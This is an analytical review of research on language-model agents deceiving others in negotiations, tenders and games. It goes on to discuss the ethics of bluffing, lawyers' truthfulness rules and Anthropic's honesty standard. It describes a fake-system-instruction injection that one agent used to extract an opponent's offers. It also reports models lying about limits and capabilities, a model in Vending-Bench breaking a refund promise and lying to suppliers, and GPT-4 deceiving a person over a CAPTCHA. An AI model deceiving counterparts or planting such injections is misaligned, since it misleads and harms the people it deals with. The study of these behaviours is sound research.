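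The clearest deception came from an agent called "Inject+Voss". It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction, asking the opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message falsely told the opponent that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Inject+Voss then used them to bargain and claimed more value than any other entrant, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 percent. The trick, which the designer had written into the agent's instructions, exploited a weakness of language models that few people share.

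The overall winner, NegoMate, reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute its success to careful private preparation, with safeguards to stop opponents from extracting its plans. NegoMate's results show that an agent can withhold information, claim a large share and still leave its partners satisfied. The partners' satisfaction ratings are only weak evidence of how later dealings would go, because the competition tested single encounters.

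Another contest, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, asks entrants to build agents that mislead their opponents, and rewards each agent for both the agreement it reaches and how well it deceives. An agent could therefore score well for deception that didn't improve its deal.

### Lies in price negotiations

*PieArena* used GPT-5 to count lies by comparing each negotiator's statements with its private instructions. Lies included invented facts, such as a boss who had forbidden a concession, and false statements about the negotiator's own limits. The link described earlier between lying and a slightly larger share of the gains comes only from completed deals over several issues, so it leaves out deals that failed because of bluffs.

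In a separate scenario, closer to the buyer-and-seller example, 13 models haggled over the price of a service. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Lies per message | Share of gains in completed deals | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 42% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 52% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 63% | 99% |
| Grok 4 | 0.21 | 53% | 97% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.12 | 45% | 94% |

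Of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied the most and Grok 3 Mini the least, yet both took less than half of the gains. GPT-5, which did best, lied at a moderate rate. Differences in bargaining skill could hide a benefit from lying, but frequent lying was not enough to get a good price.

The models also played with extra prompts that helped them track the other side's priorities and plan their next message. The planning prompt encouraged ambitious opening offers and selective explanations but did not tell them to lie. With this help, GPT-4.1 lied more, at 0.62 lies per message, and its share fell to 46 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.36 lies per message to 0.23, its share rose from 45 to 49 percent, and it closed 98 percent of its deals, up from 92. GPT-5 lied less than half as often as before, and its share fell from 63 to 60 percent. Every opponent had the same help, so these changes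 do not isolate the effect of honesty, but they show no consistent benefit from lying.

Several models lied much more when price was the only issue. OpenAI's o4-mini told 0.47 lies per message in the price scenario, compared with 0.06 in negotiations over several issues. *PieArena* suggests that this is because claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes are hard to check. But Gemini 3 Pro lied about twice as often when there were several issues.

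### Misleading claims and worse prices

Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied how much the two sides knew. Each of five models bargained with copies of itself over cheap goods such as rice and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, the deal closed at the midpoint between them.

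In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices while the other knew only its own and the range its partner's fell in. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed agent will do better. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to $3 can hold out for almost that much, while the buyer has to guess how low the seller would go.

The informed agents often misled their partners. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a "fair price". A Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its minimum price by about $1. GPT-5.2 scored the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Their averages were between 1.0 and 1.3. The prompts gave the agents a role, a reservation price and the rules, so the deception seems to have been spontaneous.

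With all five models, the informed agent nevertheless ended up with the smaller share:

| Model | Share for an informed seller | Share for an informed buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that informed agents moved toward ambitious offers from partners who did not know the informed agents' limits. When both Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents knew everything, they split the gains almost equally. An informed agent may therefore start from a price it considers fair and concede from there, while an uninformed one starts further from that price.

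This is good evidence that these models make poor use of private information, but it doesn't show that misleading claims cost them money. The experiment had no informed agents that bargained honestly, and such agents might have earned even less. Comparing the models doesn't answer the question either. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score and earned about as much as the others, but each model played against itself, so its two sides' shares had to average about half regardless of what it said.

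The experiment also gave bluffs little chance to prevent a deal, and between 97.5 and 100 percent of negotiations succeeded. The researchers drew the seller's reservation price for rice from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's from between $2.10 and $3.00, so both could always accept $2.10. An agent whose first claim went too far also had several more rounds to back down. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a misleading claim could not affect later ones.

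### Training an agent for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was its share of the available gains, or zero if there was no deal, and did not explicitly reward or penalize honesty. In one version, they trained only the buyer, against an untrained seller that did not know the buyer's limit.

The trained buyer's share rose by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When the seller was trained instead, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price rose above what the item was worth to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money by agreeing.

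Well over half of the trained buyer's improvement probably came from tougher offers, which weakens the apparent evidence that agents learn to lie because lying gets them better deals. The buyer's share still rose by about 22 points when it faced a seller that knew its true reservation price, and a false claim about that price should not fool such a seller. In an example from a version trained in both roles, the messages also changed little. They stayed bland and polite while the prices went beyond what the other side could profitably accept.

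Training one model to play both roles led the two sides to close fewer deals, which reduced their combined gains by up to 14 percent of the amount available. An agent that learns tough tactics against a soft opponent can therefore do badly when others learn the same tactics.

### The simulated tender in the Reuters review

In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 research documents on AI agents built on Chinese models. Its story, which AsiaOne published as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), describes a simulated business tender in which agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities and "doubled down" on their deception when told to try again. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports that agents using the Alibaba and Moonshot models made a false statement in 88 percent of rounds,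 and those using DeepSeek's did so in 84 percent.

These figures come from *Evolving Deception*, a March 2026 paper whose experiment also included American models. Two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and delivery time. In one scenario, neither developer can truthfully offer what the client wants, which is an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior one could finish in 10 days but would charge at least $6,500.

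The default prompt told the agents to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, but it did not tell them to lie or explicitly permit it. The 84 and 88 percent figures are from first attempts, so the agents lied before they had learned anything from the competition.

Before trying again, an agent received the result and the client's feedback, reflected on its strategy and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results before and after this step under the default prompt.

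| Model | Turns containing a falsehood | False claims per session | Contracts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | 52% → 68% | 3.6 → 3.7 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 40% → 60% | 3.0 → 3.4 | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 44% → 56% | 3.5 → 3.8 | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 64% → 78% | 3.5 → 3.9 | 6% → 48% |

The share of the Chinese models' turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, which Stan wrongly describes as a rise in the number of lies. The number of false claims rose by only 3 to 13 percent, so "doubled down" is an exaggeration, and additional lying is unlikely to explain most of the extra wins. Qwen made almost the same number of false claims as before but won more than five times as often. The agents may have learned to lie about what the client cared about, or simply to write better proposals.

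The starting win rates are also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, but each model's published first-attempt win rates as first and second bidder add up to at most 12 percent. If these agents were competing with one another, those sums should average 100 percent across the models. The true improvement could therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

To encourage honesty, the researchers also warned some agents that being caught lying would ruin their reputation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract in the ten scenarios used for this test. But Gemini and Kimi K2 were evidently not honest, since they made more than five false claims per session after the warning, compared with about 3.7 for agents without it. Their success therefore shows little about honest bidding. *Evolving Deception* concludes that honest agents can win by using more intense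 rhetoric, but it measures intensity by the number of false claims.

Even if lying clearly helped agents win contracts, the result would be hard to apply to real tenders. The client was GPT-4o, which read only the bids and was told to consider whether each bidder "explicitly" promised to meet the requirements. It could not check references or see whether the winner delivered on time. The researchers measured how many contracts the agents won but not their profit, and a developer who promises a 21-day job in 14 days could face a penalty or an angry client. Lying about ability is riskier than lying about a reservation price because doing the work will often expose the lie.

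### Lying to suppliers and customers

A simulated business can include some of these later dealings. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers and answering customers' complaints. When Claude Opus 4.6 took a version of the test in early 2026, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also told suppliers it would buy only from them while it was ordering from others, and made false claims about competitors' prices to get discounts.

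Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The instruction did not ask it to lie, but a model could easily read it as permission. The unpaid refund saved money directly, and the false quotes worked like the buyer's claim to value an item at only $75. To measure what the lies earned over the year, Andon Labs would have to compare these runs with ones where the same model bargained just as hard but told the truth. The suppliers would also need a way to discover the model's other orders and raise their prices in response. Otherwise a false promise of exclusivity would bring a risk-free discount, which a real buyer could not count on.

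## Whether models break promises because it pays

Researchers can calculate exactly how much a lie earned in a small game with known payoffs, which is hard to do in a simulated business. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for nine language models in six games with three to five players. Four of the games are the Diner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma, the public goods game and the weakest-link game, which the team also used in its study of repeated play. The other two are a fishing game, in which the players ruin a lake if they catch too much, and the El Farol Bar, which is fun only if fewer than half of the players go.

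Each game lasted one round. The model saw every player's public announcement, including its own, and then privately chose its move. It faced no penalty for choosing a different move from the one it had announced.

### What a broken promise is worth

The team calls the most that a player could gain by breaking its promise the deception incentive:

Γ_i(p) = max over a_i of u_i(a_i, p_−i) − u_i(p)

Here p is the list of moves the players announced, p_−i is the same list without player i's move, and u_i is player i's payoff. The formula assumes that everyone else keeps their word. The team then sorts each broken promise by its effect on the player and on the group:

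| Class | Player's own payoff | Group's result | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Same or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Same or lower | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or worse | 19.3% |

Suppose three players are fishing and each can catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. The model has announced two fish and the others four each, for a total of ten. If the model keeps its word, everyone gets nothing. If it catches one fish instead, the lake survives, the model earns 1 and the others earn 4 each. The deception incentive is 1, and the broken promise is win-win. Catching no fish would be altruistic, because it would save the lake but earn the model nothing.

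In the Diner's Dilemma, a diner can gain by breaking a promise at the others' expense. The diners split the bill equally. A cheap meal costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, while an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. If three diners all announce the cheap meal and keep their word, each pays $2 and comes out $3 ahead. If one switches to the expensive meal, everyone's share rises to $4. That diner comes out $6 ahead and the others only $1, so the incentive to break the promise is $3 and breaking it is selfish.

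### How often the models deviated

On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two possible moves, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to profit by deviating. The number of players made almost no difference.

Some of the gap between 72.9 and 38.4 percent in the table comes from how Shi and colleagues count opportunities. They interpret the gap as showing that models hold back when breaking a promise would hurt the group. In the weakest-link game, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If a player has announced 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 2, it would lose 4 by keeping its word. Dropping to 2 earns 2 and harms nobody, while dropping to 1 earns 1 and hurts the group. A player that cares only about money will choose 2, but the method also counts the drop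 to 1 as a selfish opportunity that the player passed up.

The Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game test restraint better, because every profitable deviation in them hurts the group. The published rates imply that the models took about three-quarters of these opportunities in the Diner's Dilemma and two-thirds in the public goods game. Both shares are close to the win-win figure, so the models showed little sign of general restraint.

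In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute tokens, while the smaller Qwen3-30B broke none. With three players, keeping a promise to give five tokens costs the giver 2.5 tokens. Qwen3-30B may have given weight to its promises, or it may have just repeated the number in its prompt.

### Promises the models did not make

The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. In the prompt, they wrote "You publicly announced", followed by a move the model had never chosen, and told the model that its goal was to maximize its payout. They did not tell it that keeping promises mattered.

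The 56.6 percent figure is hard to interpret because the researchers paired every possible announcement by the model with every situation the others could create. A player that ignored its own announcement would match it only by chance, so it would "lie" in 50 percent of scenarios in the three two-move games and 83 percent in the three six-move games, or 66.7 percent overall. GPT-5-mini had exactly these rates in every game. The average model deviated less often, so the announcements seem to have made models somewhat more likely to choose the announced move.

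A model that ignores a promise someone else wrote for it is optimizing its payoff, and it is hard to call this deceit. Its only decision came after the announcement, so it had no chance to mislead anyone.

People also seem to take promises less seriously when they don't write them themselves. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had one student decide whether to trust another, who could then cooperate or keep an extra $4 and leave the first with nothing. Both students cooperated 25 percent of the time without messages and 50 percent when the second student could write one. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), the second student could send only a preprinted promise, and both cooperated 29 percent of the time.

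It is unclear whether language models share this tendency. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, models wrote their own announcements and broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of them, depending on the model and the game. The private plans from that study are much better evidence of lying than a deviation from an assigned move.

Whether breaking a promise pays also depends on whether the other players keep theirs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, and the others get $1 each if anyone volunteers but lose $5 each if nobody does. Suppose two of three players have announced that they will volunteer. If one drops out, the deviation counts as win-win because the other is assumed to keep its word, which prevents the $5 loss and earns the one who dropped out $1. But if both drop out, all three players lose $5. GPT-5-mini took every win-win opportunity in the three-player version,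 so three copies of it would each lose $5. Dropping out pays on average only if the other volunteer breaks its promise less than one time in six.

### Whether the models recognized the breach

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* concludes that most promise-breaking happens without "verbalized awareness", meaning that the model's explanation does not acknowledge the broken promise. GPT-5.1 rated the explanations for 20,428 deviations from an announcement. About 50 percent never mentioned the announcement, and 4 percent mentioned it without acknowledging any change. Another 30 percent acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16 percent mentioned lying or breaking a promise, or included strategic reasoning.

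| Model | Scenarios with a deviation | Explanation never mentions the announcement | Explanation speaks of a breach or of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% | 2% |
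| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% | 5% |

The overall majority is narrow and depends heavily on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which account for nearly half of the explanations that never mention the announcement. Five of the nine models acknowledged the change, at least in neutral terms, in more than half of their deviations.

If a model's reasoning does not mention that it departed from its announcement, that is also weak evidence that the model did not notice. The announcement was in the prompt, and the researchers asked only for "brief reasoning", so the model could have noticed the departure and left it out.

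Explanations that do mention the announcement can be unreliable too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one game, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more." The judge gave this explanation the highest awareness score. But the researchers had chosen the announcement, so Claude had invented a deceptive motive for a choice it did not make.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) takes a sounder approach to a related problem by ruling out ignorance as an explanation for false claims. It uses a neutral question to confirm that a customer-service agent knows what a customer is entitled to, then checks whether the agent denies it when given an incentive. The amount of deception varied substantially across the 18 models and by type of service.

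### Changing what a lie can gain

Researchers can test whether models lie for gain by changing the payoffs and seeing whether the lying changes. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) did this with 18 models. Each model chose one of two moves and then wrote its own message to the other player, who chose last. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a false message could help the model.

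Eleven models misstated their moves significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Eleven also did so more often than when the other player had already chosen and the message could no longer influence that choice. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced false messages in eight models. These results are good evidence that incentives cause some of the lying, although the models tested included older ones such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests tended to respond more to the incentives.

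But players sometimes lose money by breaking a promise. When five copies of Llama 4 Maverick played the repeated Diner's Dilemma, they broke 98 percent of their promises, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Each time a player did this, it earned $3.80 less than if it had kept its promise, whatever the others ordered. Because they all did it, they still earned more than GPT-5.2 agents, which broke nearly as many promises by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one.

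Newer models also mislead others when they have little to gain. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four agents in a game with three rooms containing food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 if it has a food room to itself, less if it shares, and −1 in the death room. Only one agent knows which room is deadly. The prompt told this agent to maximize its score and that its knowledge was secret, but not to deceive anyone.

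The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 percent of games, counting withholding information as deception. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there.

The models gained little from deception, because the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91 percent of games and did about as well when it was honest. However, honesty may have worked this well only because the other agents often ignored the warnings. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one agent still entered it in 81 percent of games. In a separate test, Casey and colleagues made Qwen3.6-27B more honest by adjusting its internal activity, and its opponents mostly believed it. They avoided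 the death room and competed for the food, so Qwen got a room to itself in 27 percent of games, down from 80 percent. Slow responses may also have lost it some rooms.

When all the agents knew that one of them was informed, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90 percent to zero. The uninformed agents seem to have asked more questions, which left the informed agent to choose between telling the truth and making an outright denial.

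### Willingness and skill in LieCraft

A model that is willing to deceive may not be good at it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) measured both willingness and skill in a five-player game. At the start of each of three missions, every player secretly chooses to help the mission as a cooperator or sabotage it as a defector. The players take turns playing cards from a shared hand, and the game then reveals the cards without showing who played them. The players discuss the cards and vote on whether to continue. At the end of the mission, the cooperators can accuse someone.

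Defectors earn a bonus if they play enough sabotage cards and avoid being correctly accused. They can blame bad luck, because even five cooperators playing perfectly would produce three sabotage cards in about 9 percent of missions. The researchers used the same rules in ten scenarios, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest, and ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20 percent, and the other models between 53 and 89 percent. Some models' rates varied widely between scenarios. Gemma 3 27B, for example, always cooperated in the insurance scenario but only 19 percent of the time in the parenting one.

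Claude was the least willing to defect but the most successful when it did, while Gemini defected most often and with less success. However, more than 90 percent of Claude's defections came from the fantasy quest and a crime scenario that reverses the moral roles, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would deceive people in a hospital.

Models that made more accurate accusations of deception were generally better defectors, although Gemini was the best accuser and Claude the best defector.

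*LieCraft* describes all 12 models as willing to "outright lie", but its analysis of their successful deceptive speech found direct falsehoods in only two models, at rates of 9 percent and 1 percent. Most models relied on influencing the discussion or shifting blame to others. Shifting blame can still involve a lie if a defector accuses someone it knows to be innocent.

Models that defected less tended to win more, even though Olson and colleagues chose rewards that should give a careful lone defector a higher average score than a cooperator. The rank correlation between the models' cooperation rates and overall ratings is about 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. The models may have defected too clumsily to collect those rewards, or the more capable models may have happened to prefer cooperation. Claude came first on both measures. GPT-4o and o4-mini both usually cooperated, but GPT-4o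 came second in the ratings and o4-mini eighth.

The researchers also tested versions of the open models they had altered to refuse fewer requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. But the altered models were worse at achieving their goals.

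## Whether a lie told in a game counts as dishonesty

A LieCraft defector who blames an innocent player is doing what the game rewards, and every player knows that someone may try it. On one view, such lies are therefore weak evidence about an agent's honesty. People who play Diplomacy or poker accept that others will mislead them, so a bluff in these games wrongs nobody and is a poor guide to how the agent will behave elsewhere. The opposing view is that if developers try to build an honest system and it still misleads people, their design has failed, whatever the game allows. Unlike these players, most buyers and sellers have also never agreed to be deceived.

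The two sides are partly answering different questions: whether the other player consented to being deceived, whether anyone told the agent to be honest, and whether an agent that lies in games is more likely to lie elsewhere. The answers can differ for the same lie.

### What players consent to

The best-known defense of bluffing in business compares it to poker. Albert Carr, a consultant and author, argued in Harvard Business Review in 1968 that business is a game with its own ethics. John Paul Rollert quotes the essay at length in Chicago Booth's *Is Lying Part of Business?*. Carr thought that an executive who always told the whole truth would ignore opportunities the rules allow and be at "a heavy disadvantage". In a passage that Lee reproduces in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr likens most business bluffing to bluffing in poker, "which does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer".

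Rollert objects that poker has clear limits. A player can bluff to win a pot, but a casino will throw out anyone with an ace up their sleeve. Business has no limit that clear, and Carr's idea of bluffing included even price gouging and industrial espionage. The deception may also harm people outside the deal, who never agreed to play. Rollert cites the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that salesmanship and make-believe enriched businessmen at the community's expense.

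Carson also faults the comparison because poker players mostly bluff without words, by raising on a weak hand or looking pleased with a bad card, while business bluffs are often deliberate false statements. Diplomacy players have consented to deceit, as poker players have, but they deceive one another with words, as people do in business.

Carson would not call every false promise in a game a lie. In Carson's view, a speaker lies only if they warrant that what they say is true, which people do by default in ordinary conversation but not everywhere. Carson gives the example of the board game Risk, where false statements about one's intentions are not lies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds a similar view in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Mowshowitz treats honesty as a hard constraint with rare exceptions, one of which is Diplomacy, because the players have agreed that their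 words may be false.

This seems right for promises about moves. Under the rules, agreements are not binding, so Germany has no moral complaint if England promises support and doesn't send it. But players' consent to being deceived may not cover claims about life outside the game, such as when Cicero told an opponent that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Players who accept that an ally may attack them have not obviously agreed to be lied to about who that ally is.

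Consent is harder to find in commerce. Carson thinks it is usually permissible for negotiators to misstate their bargaining position if they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise. Because the practice is so common, they can assume that the other side's claims about its limits are false unless they have evidence to the contrary. But they can't assume this about someone who has made no such claims. An agent that states a false limit before the other side has said anything about its own therefore has no defense on Carson's account.

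Defenders of bluffing often say that everyone discounts bluffs, so nobody is really deceived. Carson replies that a bluff can work even if the listener soon sees through it. A trusting buyer may take it seriously for a few minutes, and in that time panic and make a rash offer or reveal how badly they need the deal.

### What the developers asked for

The other player's consent helps decide whether a bluff wrongs them, but not whether the agent behaved as its developers wanted. Park and colleagues' survey includes Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding, and AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that sent troops to places it wasn't planning to attack to distract its opponents. Both fit the survey's definition of deception, but bluffs and feints are good play in these games, and a poker program that never bluffed would play worse.

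Cicero is a different case because Meta was trying to make it honest. Park and colleagues argue that it lacked the ability to keep commitments, "an essential skill for an honest deal-broker". Meta can't answer this by pointing to the rules of Diplomacy, since it had chosen a stricter standard than the rules required. The failure is evidence about Meta's safeguards, but only weak evidence that Cicero had a general tendency to deceive. Many of its falsehoods probably came from imitating people.

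General-purpose models often enter a game with no instructions about honesty in the prompt, but their developers may have given them standing rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out even white lies, such as claiming to like a gift. One reason given is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Cicero's situation was nearly the opposite, because it played in an anonymous league where nobody could carry a grudge into the next game.

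Anthropic applies its honesty rule for Claude only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. Performative assertions, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views, are exempt. Claude can therefore write a persuasive essay it disagrees with, or lie to a user who has asked it to, without breaking the rule.

A false promise in Diplomacy is hard to classify in these terms. Both players know that promises may be false, but England wants Germany to take this one as its real plan, and the promise is useless if Germany doesn't. So it isn't a performance in the way that a requested essay is. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Germany consented to a game full of false promises, but it would hardly consent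 to this one if it understood England's plan. Whether Claude may deceive Germany this way depends on whether consent to the game is enough or each false belief needs its own consent. People who want to play against a Claude that bluffs could avoid the problem by all agreeing to the bluffing beforehand.

The rule is clearer for real negotiations. When Claude bargains for someone, Anthropic wants it to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude should bring the same core values to dealings with other AI agents, but it can be suspicious of an agent that acts in bad faith. Carson goes much further and would usually let a negotiator answer a bluff with a bluff.

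Claude models have not always met this standard in simulations. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lied to suppliers while running a simulated vending machine. An observer can't easily tell whether a model in such a test treats the deal as real or as a game.

### Whether lying in games carries over

Cicero's models could only play Diplomacy, so its habits in the game could not carry over to other tasks. A general-purpose model can both play Diplomacy and negotiate a lease. One worry is that such a model's lies in games might predict its lies elsewhere. Another is that training it to lie in games might make it less honest in general.

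Park and colleagues describe GPT-4 deceiving others both in a game and outside one. In the game, which had hidden killers, it eliminated players while persuading the survivors that it was innocent. In a separate test, it got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. In both cases GPT-4 had a goal that a lie would help it reach. That probably explains the deception, so these cases don't show that the game taught it to lie. In Taylor and Bergen's experiment, many models lied more when a false message could gain them something, which also suggests that incentives matter. If incentives are the main cause, a model that lies in a game may well lie in a business deal with similar payoffs.

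LieCraft gives some reason to doubt that a model's lying rate in one game predicts its conduct outside games, because some models defected much more often in some stories than in others under the same rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pattern fits a model that deceives mainly when the setting is plainly fictional or the deception serves a good cause. The difference between Gemma 3 27B's defection rates in the insurance and parenting stories is harder to explain, since parenting is no more fictional than insurance.

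LieCraft's scenarios were all games with points, so they don't show what the models would do if they thought real patients or customers were involved. A more direct test would give a model the same bargaining task many times, describing it as a game in half the trials and as a deal with real money in the rest. The researchers would have to check whether the model believed the description. A model that suspects a test may treat the "real" deal as a game, or behave better than usual because it expects to be watched.

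The evidence from training is also indirect. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit from haggling, its honesty scores fell, but those scores also came from haggling. To test whether dishonesty learned in a game carries over to other tasks, researchers could train two copies of a model on Diplomacy, rewarding both for winning but penalizing one for false statements. They could then have both copies answer customers' questions about refunds. If the unpenalized copy misled more customers, the cause would probably be what it learned in the game.

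### Bargaining for a client

An agent that negotiates for someone else has to get the client a good deal and keep the client's secrets, and it can do both without lying. Carson knows of no serious argument that withholding one's bargaining position is wrong, and the ethical difficulty arises only when the agent misstates that position.

Suppose an agent is selling a van for a client who is asking $8,500 but would accept $6,000. The buyer asks whether the client would take $7,000. The agent withholds the client's reservation price if it says that it doesn't discuss its client's limits, but misstates that price if it says that the client won't take less than $8,000. After the false answer, the buyer may pay $1,000 more or walk away from a deal that would have suited both sides.

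American lawyers have argued about this distinction for decades. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, on which most states base their rules, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the official comments, as printed in the Kansas courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*, a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side. The comments also note that, by the conventions of negotiation, price estimates and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily material facts.

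Lisa Dolak, a law professor, concludes in *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* that a lawyer is ordinarily free to misstate the client's limit. One justification she reports is that such lies are very hard to detect, so a rule against them would seriously disadvantage scrupulous lawyers. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* disagrees, stressing that "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions. The Bar Association's ethics committee has taken a stricter line than Dolak. Its 1993 opinion treats the client's actual bottom line as a material fact, as McDermott (2016) explains in *Negotiating on Behalf of Low-Income Clients*. A 2006 opinion does allow posturing, which includes understating a client's willingness to make concessions, according to the Resolution Systems Institute's *Formal Opinion 06-439*. Some states are stricter still, including Minnesota,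 whose *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* leaves out the word "material" and so forbids any knowingly false statement of fact.

Lawyers agree much more about claims that someone could check. Dolak says a lawyer may not invent a rival offer, and doing so could expose both lawyer and client to a fraud claim. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives the example of overstating a cost that is really $20 per employee. Carson describes a similar division in labor law, where a 1956 Supreme Court case required honesty about verifiable matters such as a company's profits but exempted statements about intentions.

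These rules bind lawyers, not software, but they offer a useful comparison with Anthropic's:

| The agent's reply about the van | A lawyer under Model Rule 4.1 | Claude under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't discuss my client's limits." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "My client won't take less than $8,000." | Disputed | Not allowed |
| "Another buyer has offered $8,000." (There is no other buyer.) | Not allowed | Not allowed |

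Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. If the client asked Claude to draft a bluff for the client to send, whether Claude should help would depend on Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm.

Refusing to answer can reveal information. McDermott observes that a lawyer would gladly answer if the truth helped the client, so "I'm not at liberty to say" suggests that it doesn't. An agent could avoid giving this away by refusing every time, but then it couldn't tell the other side that the client's limit is $8,000 even when that is true. McDermott thinks strict honesty rules are hardest on poor clients, who often need money quickly and will accept less, and so have the most to lose if the other side learns their limit.

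Strict rules may also make negotiators say too little. McDermott had law students negotiate over a workplace injury that could settle only for between $90,000 and $100,000. All the students who were free to bluff reached a settlement, but only half of those under a strict ban on misstating material facts did. The others said they were too afraid of revealing something harmful to discuss the facts properly. One class exercise is weak evidence, and the ban never required the students to reveal anything. An AI agent that better understood what it may withhold might be less afraid to discuss the facts.

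How much a bluff misleads also depends on how far people trust the speaker. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) discusses an October 2025 American Bar Association opinion on lawyers who act as neutral mediators. On Waldman's reading, a party's lawyer can say "This is our final offer" when it isn't, because the other side expects posturing, but a mediator can't falsely vouch for the same offer, because people take mediators at their word. An AI agent with a client is in the lawyer's position. But if its developer has publicly promised that it almost never lies, people may trust it as they would a mediator, and the same bluff would mislead them more.
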